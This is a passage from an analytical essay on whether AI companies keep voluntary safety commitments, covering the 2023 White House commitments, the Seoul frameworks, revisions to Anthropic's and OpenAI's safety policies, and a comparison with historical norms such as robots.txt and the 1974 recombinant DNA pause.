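Robots.txt has less legal support in the United States than in the European Union. In December 2025 a US federal judge hearing a publisher's case against OpenAI compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, and rejected the argument that ignoring it amounted to breaking a technical lock. The copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to follow robots.txt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed that chapter, but Meta and xAI have not. Robots.txt was a courtesy for three decades, and began to gain some legal backing only after companies had a serious reason to ignore it.

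### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House (2023) announced eight more signatories that September, and Apple joined the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release, protect their models' parameters and share information about risks. On the day of the first announcement, O'Brien and Miller pointed out that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

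Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was about 50%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. Most companies scored zero on protecting model parameters, an especially weak area.

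These scores depend on what companies published, so a company that protected its models well but published nothing about it would score badly. The study also has no measurement from before July 2023, so it can't separate what companies did because of the commitments from what they would have done anyway. King and Lenox could make that comparison for the chemical industry because factories had to report their emissions. Some of the commitments were worded so vaguely that the researchers had to decide what counted as meeting them. The researchers considered the lack of any way to monitor the commitments a key design flaw.

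The companies made more demanding promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, including Chinese and Emirati developers, and the number later rose to twenty. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define what level of risk from a model would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

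By late 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. The non-profit SaferAI assessed these against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries and scored them between 8% and 35%. The criteria were stricter than anything the companies had agreed to in Seoul, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Eight other companies had promised frameworks but not published them, which is a clearer breach. No government penalised those eight, and the Seoul text gave no government the power to do so.

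The White House accord of September 2026 corrects one fault of the 2023 commitments by calling for outside evaluators, but it still leaves enforcement to the industry. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message to the companies as "police yourselves", though the accord leaves room for future "laws or regulations".

### Anthropic's promise to pause

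Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known attempt by an AI company to bind itself in advance. Its first version, in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

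The February 2026 rewrite divided the policy into two parts. One part sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals. The other describes measures the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic says of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished.
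- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- A single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

An executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor repeated.

Critics replied that Anthropic had known about competition in 2023 and could have written down that the promise depended on what rivals did, if that was what it meant. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is milder. It agrees that Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause,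 but stresses that the company didn't lower any existing safeguard and added regular risk reports.

Both accounts are right about different things. The earlier policy did lead Anthropic to build new filters against biological and chemical misuse. The company kept the parts it could carry out alone and withdrew the part that might have required it to stop while others continued. This is roughly what the invented example with three developers would predict.

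Anthropic had made smaller changes earlier. In May 2025 it narrowed its third-level security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, and it put that level of safeguards into effect the same month. It argued that the threats in question didn't justify protection against insiders. That may be right, but because the company revised the requirement just as it fell due, outsiders couldn't tell whether it did so to correct the standard or to make it easier to meet.

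The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaces the old commitment to pause with commitments that depend on competitors. The two that could require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
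| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay as needed to match or exceed their safety |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a better safeguard at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A conditional promise is sensible in principle, because a developer need not fear being the only one to restrain itself. But these conditions do not cover the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. Independent audits of its rivals could supply some of that information.

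The policy has gone through nine versions, five of them in 2026. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting a trust set up to protect the company's mission, and the company publishes each new version with a list of the differences. A change in April gave the trust power to request outside reviews, so not all of the changes loosened the policy. The policy is separate from the documents Anthropic uses to address California's SB 53, so that law's duty to follow a published framework probably doesn't cover everything in the policy.

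In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold for accelerated AI research, "based on what we expect from future models", according to a stock market filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Under the 2024 wording, Anthropic would have needed adequate safeguards to continue training. The determination now leads to outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, and to a delay only if one of the conditions about competitors applies.

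On 30 November, Anthropic paused anyway, suspending the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). An April amendment to its policy had made clear that the company might pause even if none of the policy's conditions applied. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast it proceeds.

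The pause is evidence against the most cynical reading of the February rewrite, and it shows that a company can hold back without having promised to. But it covers release, not training, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July text as the current policy on 2 December, so a competitor deciding whether to slow down too had no written term to rely on.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

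The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these limits with a requirement for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and moved the danger of mass persuasion out of the framework.

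OpenAI also added a clause that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon afterwards. OpenAI's answer is in the clause's conditions, under which it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

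The duty to announce is valuable because, without it, rivals and regulators could not be sure whether anything had changed. The other conditions are weaker than they look. Once a dangerous system is on the market, a second one may add little to the overall risk, so a company could often meet the condition on risk. A company can also remain more protective than a careless rival while becoming much less protective than it was the year before. If several developers had the same clause, each could in turn relax its safeguards to slightly above those of the least careful developer.

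Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore both made their promises depend on how competitors behave. Anthropic's obligations would tighten if its rivals behaved well, while OpenAI's would loosen if a rival behaved badly. Neither approach gives the public much protection against a single reckless company.

The framework did constrain OpenAI when it slowed work on Astra in August 2026. That same month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The attack on Hugging Face had exposed gaps in OpenAI's safeguards, so the company had good reasons to revise the framework. But OpenAI was again able to change the rules just as they were starting to restrict one of its models.

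### The six cases compared

The table answers the six questions for each historical case. The answers are judgements, and some simplify a good deal of disagreement.

| Norm | Problem visible and measured? | Clear rule? | Burden | Could others see a breach? | Who could punish it? | Law, funding or contracts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on recombinant DNA, 1974 | Feared but not measured | Yes | Low and temporary | Mostly, through publication | NIH, by withholding grants | Grant conditions within two years | Held until NIH relaxed the rules |
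| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Yes, fallout | Yes | Rose each year | Yes in the open air, less so underground | Only the other side, by resuming tests | None until the 1963 treaty | Lapsed after almost three years |
| Responsible Care, 1980s | Yes, emissions and accidents | No, practices without targets | Largely each company's choice | Rarely | The association, which avoided expelling anyone | Condition of membership | Survived, with no detected cut in pollution |
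| Do Not Track, 2011 | Partly | No, the meaning was in dispute | High for advertisers | Rarely, because data use was hidden | Nobody, unless a site had promised | None; a narrower signal gained legal force later | Lapsed by 2019 |
| Robots.txt, 1994 | Yes, overloaded servers | Yes | Low until AI training | Yes, unless a crawler hid its identity | Websites, by blocking | Little until the EU code | Held for decades, now weakening |
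| AI safety promises, 2023 | Partly, with ambiguous tests | Rarely | Rising | Rarely | Mostly critics and staff | Partly, through SB 53 and the EU code | Companies kept some and loosened the strictest |

A low burden is the clearest common condition among the norms that people followed. Biologists gave up a few experiments for a limited time, and search engines gave up pages they barely needed. Both norms also had a rule clear enough that people could tell whether they were obeying it. Responsible Care survived without such a rule, but a norm that requires so little can last without achieving much.

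Compliance lapsed when it was or became burdensome and no outsider could make breaking the commitment more burdensome. This was true of the nuclear moratorium, Do Not Track and Anthropic's promise to pause. It was also true of robots.txt, which weakened recently after working well enough for decades under almost the same wording.

Visible harm made less difference than one might expect. The biologists had almost no data on harm, yet their pause held better than the nuclear test moratorium, whose supporters could measure fallout. Being able to see a breach was also not enough by itself to prevent one, since the Soviet Union resumed testing openly.

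Norms didn't need legal or financial backing while compliance required little sacrifice. Once it required more, the arrangements that held best were backed by an outside authority, such as NIH's grant conditions and Global Privacy Control. NIH attached its conditions while scientists were still observing the pause. For Do Not Track and the moratorium, binding rules came only after the voluntary versions had failed, and they covered less than the original promises.
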